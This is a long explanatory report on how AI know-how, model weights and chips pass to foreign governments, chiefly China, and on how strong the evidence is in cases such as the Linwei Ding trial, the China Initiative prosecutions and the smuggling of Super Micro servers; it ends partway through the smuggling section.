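# How AI capabilities reach foreign governments, and what counts as evidence

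## What can pass to a foreign government, and what a claim about it must show

Commercial firms, most of them American, build the strongest AI systems. Some of what they build or know reaches foreign governments, lawfully through sales and published research, and unlawfully through theft and smuggling. Most of the public evidence concerns movement from the United States to China. That evidence is uneven, because it is far easier to show that someone took something than that a state received it or asked for it. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco upheld former Google engineer Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, but in the same ruling overturned his conviction for economic espionage. According to Reuters, in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that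 the theft would benefit China's government.

### Know-how, models and compute

Know-how covers designs, source code, training methods and the experience of the people who use them. Prosecutors said that Ding took know-how about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, including chip blueprints. The value of such material depends on who gets it. To use a blueprint for an AI chip, the recipient needs a factory that can make the chip, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Using a manual on how to keep thousands of chips working on a single training run takes engineers who understand it and a cluster to try it on. Some know-how is not written down. An engineer who has trained large models remembers which settings failed, and a rival can get that knowledge only by hiring the engineer.

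A trained model is a file of model weights, the numbers set by training. Whoever has the file can run the model with chips and fairly ordinary software, far less than the developer needed to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The holder can train the model further for their own purposes and remove the refusals the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the copy. But the file doesn't contain an account of how the developer made the model, so a recipient with nothing else has a model that will become outdated and no instructions for building the next one. A customer who only uses a model over the internet is in a weaker position, since the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can close the account.

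Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A recipient learns nothing from a shipment of chips, but a laboratory that has good engineers and is short of chips can use them immediately. Chips also age, and if they are rented, their owner can switch them off.

### The channels

A channel is a route by which know-how, a model or computing power can pass from a firm to a foreign government, directly or through an intermediary.

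AI capabilities can reach a foreign government through people, open publication or weak security. A foreign company may hire an engineer who brings experience, or an insider may copy files before leaving, and the two can look much alike from outside. Researchers publish their methods, and some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including foreign armies. Weak security means that an intruder could get into servers, accounts or offices, whether or not anyone has tried.

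Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The copier sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's ability, even though the copier never obtains the weights.

Compute can reach a foreign government through smuggling, usually by diversion, which means sending export-controlled chips to a destination other than the one declared. A customer can also rent compute, using chips over a network while they stay in a data centre elsewhere. The simplest channel is an ordinary sale, in which a government, or a contractor working for one, buys the chips or a subscription.

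### Five levels of claim

People use "theft" and "espionage" for claims of very different strength. These claims fall into five levels, each requiring a new fact. To illustrate them, suppose a Californian developer keeps the weights of its best model on a server that forty outside contractors can read.

This is *exposure*, which means that a channel was open, whether or not anything passed through it. The access list is enough to prove exposure.

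*Transfer* means that something passed to a foreign person or firm. Suppose the server's logs record that one contractor's account copied the whole file. The logs show that a copy left the server, but not where it went. Proving transfer also requires evidence that a foreign person or firm received the copy, such as the same file on a foreign start-up's machine.

Now the start-up wins a contract to supply its country's defence ministry with a chatbot. The contract alone does not show *state receipt*, which means that a government body obtained or used what passed, because the start-up may have sold the ministry a different model. An inspection, a leak or a technical match must link the ministry's chatbot to the Californian weights.

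*State knowledge or direction* is two claims, and dates often show which one the evidence supports. If a ministry official mentions the origin of the weights in an email after delivery, the ministry knew where they came from. Direction requires an order, payment or promise that came before the copying and caused it. A ministry that bought the chatbot in good faith neither knew about the copying nor directed it.

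*Agency complicity*, the strongest claim, is that an intelligence service ran the transfer or knowingly let it happen. Messages from an intelligence officer instructing the contractor would show that the service ran it. Showing that the service knowingly let it happen would require something like an internal file that makes clear the service learned of the plan, could have stopped it and chose not to. If the instructions came from an official in the ministry of industry, they would support only a claim of state direction, because that ministry is not an intelligence service.

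Real cases do not always follow this order. An intelligence service can order a theft that fails, which is direction without transfer. An army can download an open-weight model from a public website, which is state receipt without theft. American criminal law does not follow the scale either. Economic espionage, under 18 U.S.C. § 1831, is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, so the charge depends on the thief's state of mind. A prosecutor can therefore win a conviction when no government received anything, and can lose a case in which one did if intent or knowledge is not proved.

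### Private firms and the Chinese state

In many disputed cases, something has been transferred to a private company in China, and people disagree about whether the government has thereby received it.

A private firm and its government differ in ownership and purpose. The firm has shareholders, customers and rivals, and if it obtains a competitor's secret, it has commercial reasons to keep it to itself. CNA's *Fused Together* (2024) records that the battery maker CATL, accused by American lawmakers of military ties, replied that it "is not controlled by the Chinese government". Beijing's conduct offers some support for the distinction. In late 2020 it began a regulatory crackdown on private technology companies, which it has since softened, most visibly with a Private Economy Promotion Law in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*. ITIF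 (2021), a Washington think tank, asked why Beijing needed so many new data rules and antitrust fines to restrain Chinese companies if none of them is truly private. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2026) reports that local governments steer AI firms through financial support rather than the command and control many observers had assumed.

Others think the distinction matters little. CNA, an American research organisation, argues that the Communist Party has methodically extended its oversight since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012 and can now monitor and influence private firms' decisions much more than before. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) says it does so through party cells (Communist Party branches inside companies), golden shares (small state holdings that carry special rights) and pressure. *Party-state capitalism in China*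 (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai) describes an economy in which the party's political survival comes before development and entrepreneurs must follow the party line. But the influence of party cells varies a good deal from firm to firm, and the existence of one shows less about party control than people suppose. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, from the newsletter ChinAI, pokes fun at China watchers who have "read one article about those party committees" and think there is nothing left to discuss.

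Sun (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* that the state hardly needs control. Unitree, a Hangzhou maker of robot dogs, signed a pledge in 2022 not to weaponise its machines. Two years later, Chinese state television showed Unitree robots carrying assault rifles in a military exercise. Unitree said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made the modifications, and Sun largely believes it. In Sun's account, a chain of ordinary incentives brought the robots to the military without anyone having to give an order. The state gave Unitree a status that brought tax breaks and access to procurement. Nearly 30 Chinese universities bought its products, including at least five on American or Canadian export control lists for military-related work. A ministry also put Unitree's founder on a standards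 committee alongside a defence conglomerate's research institute.

If Sun is right, a state can receive a firm's technology without directing the firm or getting its consent. The example is limited as evidence about stolen or smuggled technology, because Unitree's consumer robots are sold openly, including on Amazon, and a firm may guard a secret more closely than a product. Sun also treats the fact that Unitree's 364-page share prospectus never mentions the military as evidence for the system, but a firm with no military dealings would also have left the military out of its prospectus.

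### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

A law and a policy turn this general argument into a more definite inference. The law is China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 28 June 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner's 2017 *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*) and must keep secret whatever they learn of that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help. Tanner found no definition of "intelligence" in the law and no express right to refuse. A company may complain about an agency that exceeds its powers, but possibly only to the agency itself, and the law provides no way to suspend the demand in the meantime. The law punishes obstruction, but it is unclear whether failing to help counts as obstruction.

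Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, reads the duty as covering Chinese citizens who live abroad, foreign companies' operations in China (but not their parent companies) and, probably, Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. On that reading, it applies to a Chinese citizen who works for an AI developer in California and to the same developer's office in Shanghai.

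Tanner and Carlsson disagree about a change made shortly before the law passed. The May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner sees this as a concession but doubts its practical value, because officials can still approach staff as individuals. Carlsson thinks the drafters dropped the list on purpose, so that "organisations" would cover every type. They also stress different articles on what the agencies may collect. Tanner points to Articles 2 to 4, which tie intelligence work to almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. Carlsson cites Article 11, which concerns foreign activities that could harm China's security and interests. A demand for a rival company's chip design fits Articles 2 to 4 much more easily than Article 11.

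Commentators also disagree about how much the law matters in practice. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, has defended Article 7 as "often misunderstood" and called Western fears of party influence over companies overblown. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) quotes this defence and rejects it. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) wrote only that China's security laws "may" compel Chinese staff of American firms to assist intelligence work. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* says the law codifies existing practice while adding significant new principles. Carlsson goes further and says that it changed nothing in practice for Chinese citizens, who cannot refuse because of power and custom. If Carlsson is right, Article 7 is weaker evidence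 than its fame suggests, and repealing it would not be reassuring.

The law supports the claim that a file is exposed to the Chinese state once a Chinese firm holds it, because the state then has a channel for getting it. A claim that the state has used that channel needs separate evidence. Carlsson, writing eight years after the law took effect, cites no case in which an agency used Article 7 to get technology from a company.

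### Military-civil fusion

The policy, military-civil fusion, aims to join China's civilian and defence economies so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can draw on civilian technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the party set up a central commission to run it, headed by Xi, with counterpart commissions in every province (*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, 2026).

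American officials have described the policy as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said in 2019 that companies in China must by law share their technologies with the military, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim in 2020, adding "under penalty of law". *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* also treats participation as a requirement. McFaul and colleagues describe something closer to procurement reform, in which the state lowers barriers so that civilian firms can compete for defence contracts, with mixed success. Another Washington think tank, CNAS (2021), takes a position between these two. It accepts that Chinese companies have on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military, but it faults the first Trump administration for trying to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an "active" participant in the policy,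 while producing little evidence of harm.

The current scope of military-civil fusion is harder to judge now that Beijing has largely stopped mentioning it. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, and the outline of the Five-Year Plan issued in March 2026 omits it. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* argues that Beijing is concealing the policy, noting that the party kept the strategy in its charter when it revised the document in 2022 and that provincial commissions were still at work in 2025. This is good evidence that the policy survives, but little evidence of how much technology moves under it. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes a broader successor or companion policy, National Strategic Integration, which appears to run through the same central commission, and calls it a "black box".

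Contract records give firmer evidence about one part of the system. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of them were companies that reported no state ownership, although state firms and defence-linked institutes took eleven of the top fifteen places. The study does not establish whether military-civil fusion brought the private firms in. Across all the notices, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. So many willing bidders fit poorly with Pompeo's picture of firms handing over technology under threat of punishment. But the notices cover only public, unclassified purchases, and a forced handover would not appear among them.

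## Prosecutions of insiders accused of taking AI secrets

The PLA's award notices record only purchases that the army chose to publish. The best-tested public evidence about thefts comes from criminal trials, where defence lawyers can challenge every document and prosecutors must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. For AI, the fullest trial record is that of *United States v. Linwei Ding*. A San Francisco jury found Ding guilty in January 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Less than seven months later, the judge overturned the economic espionage part of the verdict.

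### How the files left Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips and machines there. Google logged its employees' file transfers to outside services. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Ding got around this by copying text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company MacBook, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this on and off from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

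Within a month of the first upload, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on software to speed up machine learning, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a cluster management system, software that distributes work among thousands of chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

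The Chinese state appears in the indictment only from November 2023, six months after the main uploads ended. That month, Ding circulated a presentation that quoted national policies on AI. He also gave an affiliate of the Beijing start-up incubator MiraclePlus a seven per cent stake in Zhisuan in return for investment, and pitched the company at a MiraclePlus conference. A Zhisuan document he later circulated mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December, an internal memo listed Chinese government agencies and universities among Zhisuan's intended customers. Ding also prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

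Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he was in China and uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Later that month he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned. On 29 December, Google learned of the Beijing pitch, searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

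Reports of the case give very different figures for what he took because they count different things. The largest figure, 1,255 documents or an estimated 14,000 pages, covers everything the government said he moved between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The indictment's "more than 1,000 unique files" is a rounder count of the same uploads. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors set out to prove that 105 documents, about one in twelve, were trade secrets. After the verdict, the Justice Department gave a figure of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, which probably describes those 105 documents. The "thousands of pages" in many news stories could refer to either total.

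### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories, from chip specifications to network cards, and charged each twice, as theft under 18 U.S.C. § 1832 and as economic espionage under § 1831. The two offences share most of their elements.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authority | The same |
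| Who stands to gain | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| State of mind about the gain | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Kind of gain | Economic | Any benefit |
| Harm to the owner | The thief intends it or knows it will follow | No such element |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

For both offences, the information must have economic value because others do not know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A "foreign instrumentality" includes a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. If Zhisuan had been a state enterprise, intending to enrich it would have been enough for § 1831. Because it was Ding's own private start-up, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the state.

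Before trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments. Although the section's title includes the word "espionage", its text does not require contact with a government, and a thief who never hands over the secrets may still have intended to benefit one. The benefit need not be economic, since Congress also meant to cover reputational, strategic and tactical advantages. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in New York, had taken the same view on sponsorship when it upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

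Under these rulings, the verdict would not have established whether any Chinese official knew of, wanted or received the files, even if every count against Ding had survived.

Chhabria allowed the espionage counts to go to trial mainly because of evidence that Zhisuan was marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments. He was less convinced by the argument that Ding knew of China's AI plans and wanted to advance them. It seemed "dubious", he wrote, that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing".

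### The trial and the acquittal

The defence told the jury that this was a dispute over employment rules. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, said "you can be a bad employee" and "that is not a crime", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets, since more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them and the company labelled its confidential material inconsistently. It also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors answered that the files let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. After an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

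In the Justice Department's announcement, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI's counterintelligence division said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". That claim went beyond the verdict, because the jurors had to decide whether Ding intended or knew that a government would benefit, not whether he was acting for one.

A judge can set aside a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have found an element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing in May 2026 that they faced an "uphill battle" over the espionage counts, Courthouse News reported, and in June he called their case on intent a "real stretch". His main concern was that the charged thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but the prosecutors' evidence of an interest in government customers dated from September 2023 and later. If Ding formed the intention only then,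 he did not have it when he copied the files.

The government had two replies. Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome said that a reasonable jury could conclude that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies "as far back as May 2022" and had only carried out the plan later. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime because it involved the same secrets and scheme. That would mean the theft was still going on when the state connection appeared. Chhabria doubted that a completed theft could be committed again by downloading the same files. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

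That exchange makes the acquittal narrower than it appears. If prosecutors had argued from the start that the December download was a theft, they would have had evidence of Ding's dealings with the state from the same weeks. That might still not have been enough, because Chhabria also found the evidence itself weak.

In June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He said nothing at trial suggested that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in government. At most, he said, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google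 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

The distinction between profiting from a government and benefiting it is hard to maintain in every case. Someone who sells a city a supercomputer knows the city will benefit from having it, and in 2025 Chhabria himself had accepted that a plan to serve government customers could satisfy the statute. The distinction is more convincing for the presentation and the talent-programme application. A founder seeking money will describe the company in terms of whatever the funder cares about, so a promise to advance China's computing power is weak evidence that advancing it was the motive.

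Ding's clumsiness also counted in his favour. Chhabria called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Here it weakened Boome's argument, which depended on Ding having had a settled plan from May 2022.

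Some press accounts misstated what prosecutors had failed to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that they had never proved Ding "was working for China", and Law360 wrote of collusion with the Chinese government. Prosecutors did not have to prove either. They had to prove only an intended or known benefit, and they failed to do so even with Ding's devices and the contents of his accounts. An acquittal for lack of evidence does not rule out an undiscovered state connection, but the public record of this case contains no sign that a government body received or requested the files. Even the claim that the files were transferred is true only in a limited sense, because Ding, a Chinese national running a Chinese company, had them himself, and prosecutors did not need to show that anyone else at Zhisuan ever opened one.

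On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison. According to the Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of theft, received 46 months, though the files he took concerned missile detection and were developed for the American government.

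The Justice Department has appealed the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The judge acquitted after the jury had convicted, so an appeals court that sided with the government could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

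### Sanctions after the acquittal

On 19 October 2026, with both appeals pending, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus's management company and on three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The department had first used the act eight months before these sanctions, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

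The act sets a much lower standard than a criminal trial. Under its text in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sanctions require the president to determine that a foreign person knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed to, or be reasonably likely to lead to, a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. "Knowingly" also covers people who should have known. The test does not mention a foreign government, and the sanctions can take effect without a jury's agreement.

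A further clause covers anyone who gave significant financial or other support to such a theft, and it does not include the word "knowingly". *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (IANS, 2026) reports that the State Department found MiraclePlus had provided financial or other support connected to the theft. Under the support clause, the department did not have to show that the incubator knew of any stolen files. MiraclePlus had been attracted by Ding's claims of experience with Google's systems, and it took its stake in Zhisuan six months after the main uploads ended. The other three entities are on the list because of their ownership or control ties to MiraclePlus.

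The act applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023, and Ding had by then been uploading files for more than seven months. The finding against Zhisuan must therefore be based on the uploads from early 2023, the December download, or both. The Treasury has frozen the entities' property under US jurisdiction and prohibited Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

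Officials described the case more cautiously than they had in January. In IANS's account, the State Department cited only the seven theft convictions and said that Ding had stolen to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies. It no longer said that he had stolen for China's government. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), a translated report from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, said that a jury had convicted Ding of spying for China, and it left out the acquittal. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

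On the same facts, a jury convicted on 14 counts, a judge upheld seven of them, and the State Department imposed sanctions under a law that does not require a finding about a foreign state. The sanctions do not prove Chinese espionage, because the department did not need to find that it occurred and, judging by its published account, did not do so.

### Iran, North Korea and a pigment factory

In February 2026, the Justice Department charged three Silicon Valley engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, with stealing trade secrets on processor security and cryptography. It alleged that they moved files to unauthorised places, including Iran. According to the indictment, one of them copied hundreds of files from Google to a messaging platform. Before a trip to Iran in December 2023, the same engineer photographed a screen showing another chip company's secrets, and a device linked to her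 opened the pictures while she was there. The indictment also charges conspiracy and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone meant to help the Iranian government. If the allegations are true, they show that the person accused of taking the files opened some in Iran. Proving that anyone else there received them would require separate evidence. Processor security is also fairly different from the knowledge needed to train large AI models.

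By contrast, the evidence about North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at Western companies under false identities is strongest on the state's role. American officials say the North Korean government sends the workers abroad and takes most of their pay, partly to fund its weapons programmes. The method depends on helpers in the United States. The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, and a helper there keeps it switched on so that someone overseas can work through it. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to 102 months in prison in July 2025. Her operation had placed workers at more than 300 American companies, including a Silicon Valley technology firm, and brought in over $17 million.

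North Korea mostly gained wages in these cases, but there are exceptions. In June 2025, prosecutors in Massachusetts alleged that an overseas member of one such scheme had opened files belonging to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including export-controlled technical data. If true, controlled technology reached someone working in a state-run scheme, though prosecutors did not say in the charge whether the files reached a weapons designer or an AI laboratory in North Korea. An AI company that unknowingly hires such a worker risks exposing its source code, because software engineers need access to it to do their jobs.

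The Pangang case seemed to offer prosecutors a better chance of tying a theft to a state. Pangang is a state-owned steel group in Sichuan, so they could argue that the company was a foreign instrumentality, which they could not say of Zhisuan. The secrets were DuPont's methods for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In 2014, a jury convicted Walter Liew, a Californian consultant who had sold the technology to Pangang companies, of economic espionage and other crimes, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. In July 2026, a few days into a trial due to last a month, the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against the companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. The dismissal left Liew's conviction in place, but no jury has decided whether the companies that paid him were guilty. In November, prosecutors won a trade-secrets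 verdict against another Chinese company, the telecoms maker Huawei. *DOJ Gets a Symbolic Win Against Huawei and Chinese Theft* (Sexton, 2026) welcomed the verdict as a symbolic victory.

### The China Initiative

Other judges before Chhabria had overruled a jury, or stepped in after one deadlocked, in cases about technology and China. Several of those cases came from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The programme soon extended to academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations on grant forms.

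In 2020, prosecutors charged Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, with defrauding NASA by concealing his work for a university in Beijing. At trial, an FBI agent admitted wrongly telling Hu's university that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury deadlocked, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu, ruling that no rational jury could conclude from the evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but the trial judge threw out his fraud convictions and an appeals court reversed the last remaining count in 2024. None of the three was charged with stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors won other cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative, including that of the Harvard chemist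 Charles Lieber, who was convicted of lying about his Chinese funding.

In 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled a database of the initiative's cases, since the Justice Department had never published a complete list. It included 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, and nearly nine in ten were of Chinese heritage. The conviction figure makes the programme look weaker than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The charges are more revealing, since only about a quarter of the cases included an alleged violation of the Economic Espionage Act, which contains both § 1831 and § 1832.

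Before the initiative began, the law professor Andrew Kim studied prosecutions under that act, sorting defendants by surname. His 2018 article in the Cardozo Law Review found that 17 per cent of defendants had Chinese names in the years up to 2009, compared with 52 per cent between 2009 and 2015. About a fifth of the defendants with Chinese names were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate among defendants with Western names. Surnames are only a rough guide to ethnicity and don't indicate citizenship. The higher rate is consistent with prosecutors bringing weaker cases against people of Chinese descent, but it could also partly reflect the greater difficulty of proving cases when the evidence is in China.

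The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its National Security Division, said that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. But his review found that the department had acted on genuine national security concerns, and he saw no sign that prejudice had influenced its decisions. By the department's own count, about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and around 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

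### Which thefts reach a court

Those percentages describe prosecutions, and prosecutions depend partly on where investigators look. Suppose two groups of 1,000 engineers each contain ten thieves. If investigators examine half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about five thieves in the first and one in the second. A table of convictions would then make the first group look five times as dishonest, even if every conviction was sound.

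American enforcement does focus on rival countries. The Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in 2023 to keep sensitive technology from reaching adversary states. In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, but he let the case proceed. A government can have good reasons to watch its main rival more closely than its allies, but the resulting number of cases is then not independent evidence that the rival steals more.

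Lists of cases can also mislabel the charges. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *DOJ China Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020) puts its technology cases under the heading "Economic Espionage", but several are indictments for ordinary trade-secret theft. Anyone counting the entries would be counting accusations, some of them for an offence that involves no foreign government.

Some thefts never appear in court records. Google had the records of Ding's uploads for more than a year and a half, but looked through them only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing. An insider who copied the same files without appearing in public might have gone undetected. Companies that discover a theft may keep quiet to protect their share price or their customers' trust. When the best evidence of a foreign government's role comes from an intercepted message or a human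 source, prosecutors may charge simple theft or bring no case, because using that evidence in open court could expose how they got it. Court records therefore probably understate the number of thefts, and they are likely to miss a larger share of those run by a competent intelligence service than of those by people like Ding.

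## Smuggled chips and rented compute: indictments and estimates

Chips are easier to trace than copied files. A server has a serial number, a declared buyer and an expected location, so an inspector can look for it. This has let researchers estimate how much computing power has reached China illegally, which is much harder to do for stolen know-how. They know far less about who uses the chips there.

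### What the export controls forbid

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The rule also covers re-export, so a company in Malaysia that bought servers from an American supplier needs a licence to send them on to China. Commerce introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In 2024 the American chip designer Nvidia released the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the rules. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Commerce required a licence for them too, in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

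In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, reversing what The Wire China (2026) calls years of export control policy. The sales still need a licence. Commerce had presumed it would refuse applications for chips of this class, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has since complained that the administration failed to "carefully vet and reject" H200 applications, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

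On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case in which the defendants had tried to export 1,600 H200s, among other chips. Exporters can now send H200s to China legally if they have the right paperwork.

### How the Super Micro scheme worked

The largest smuggling case so far concerns servers that Super Micro, a Californian company, builds with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they called a broker and "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method.

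The scheme needed a buyer outside China. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order. Company-1 bought the servers as if for its own use, and its executives and the defendants prepared false documents to support that pretense. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

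Company-1 now had to account for servers it no longer had. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines, to get through an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them, and then putting the dummies back in Super Micro's boxes.

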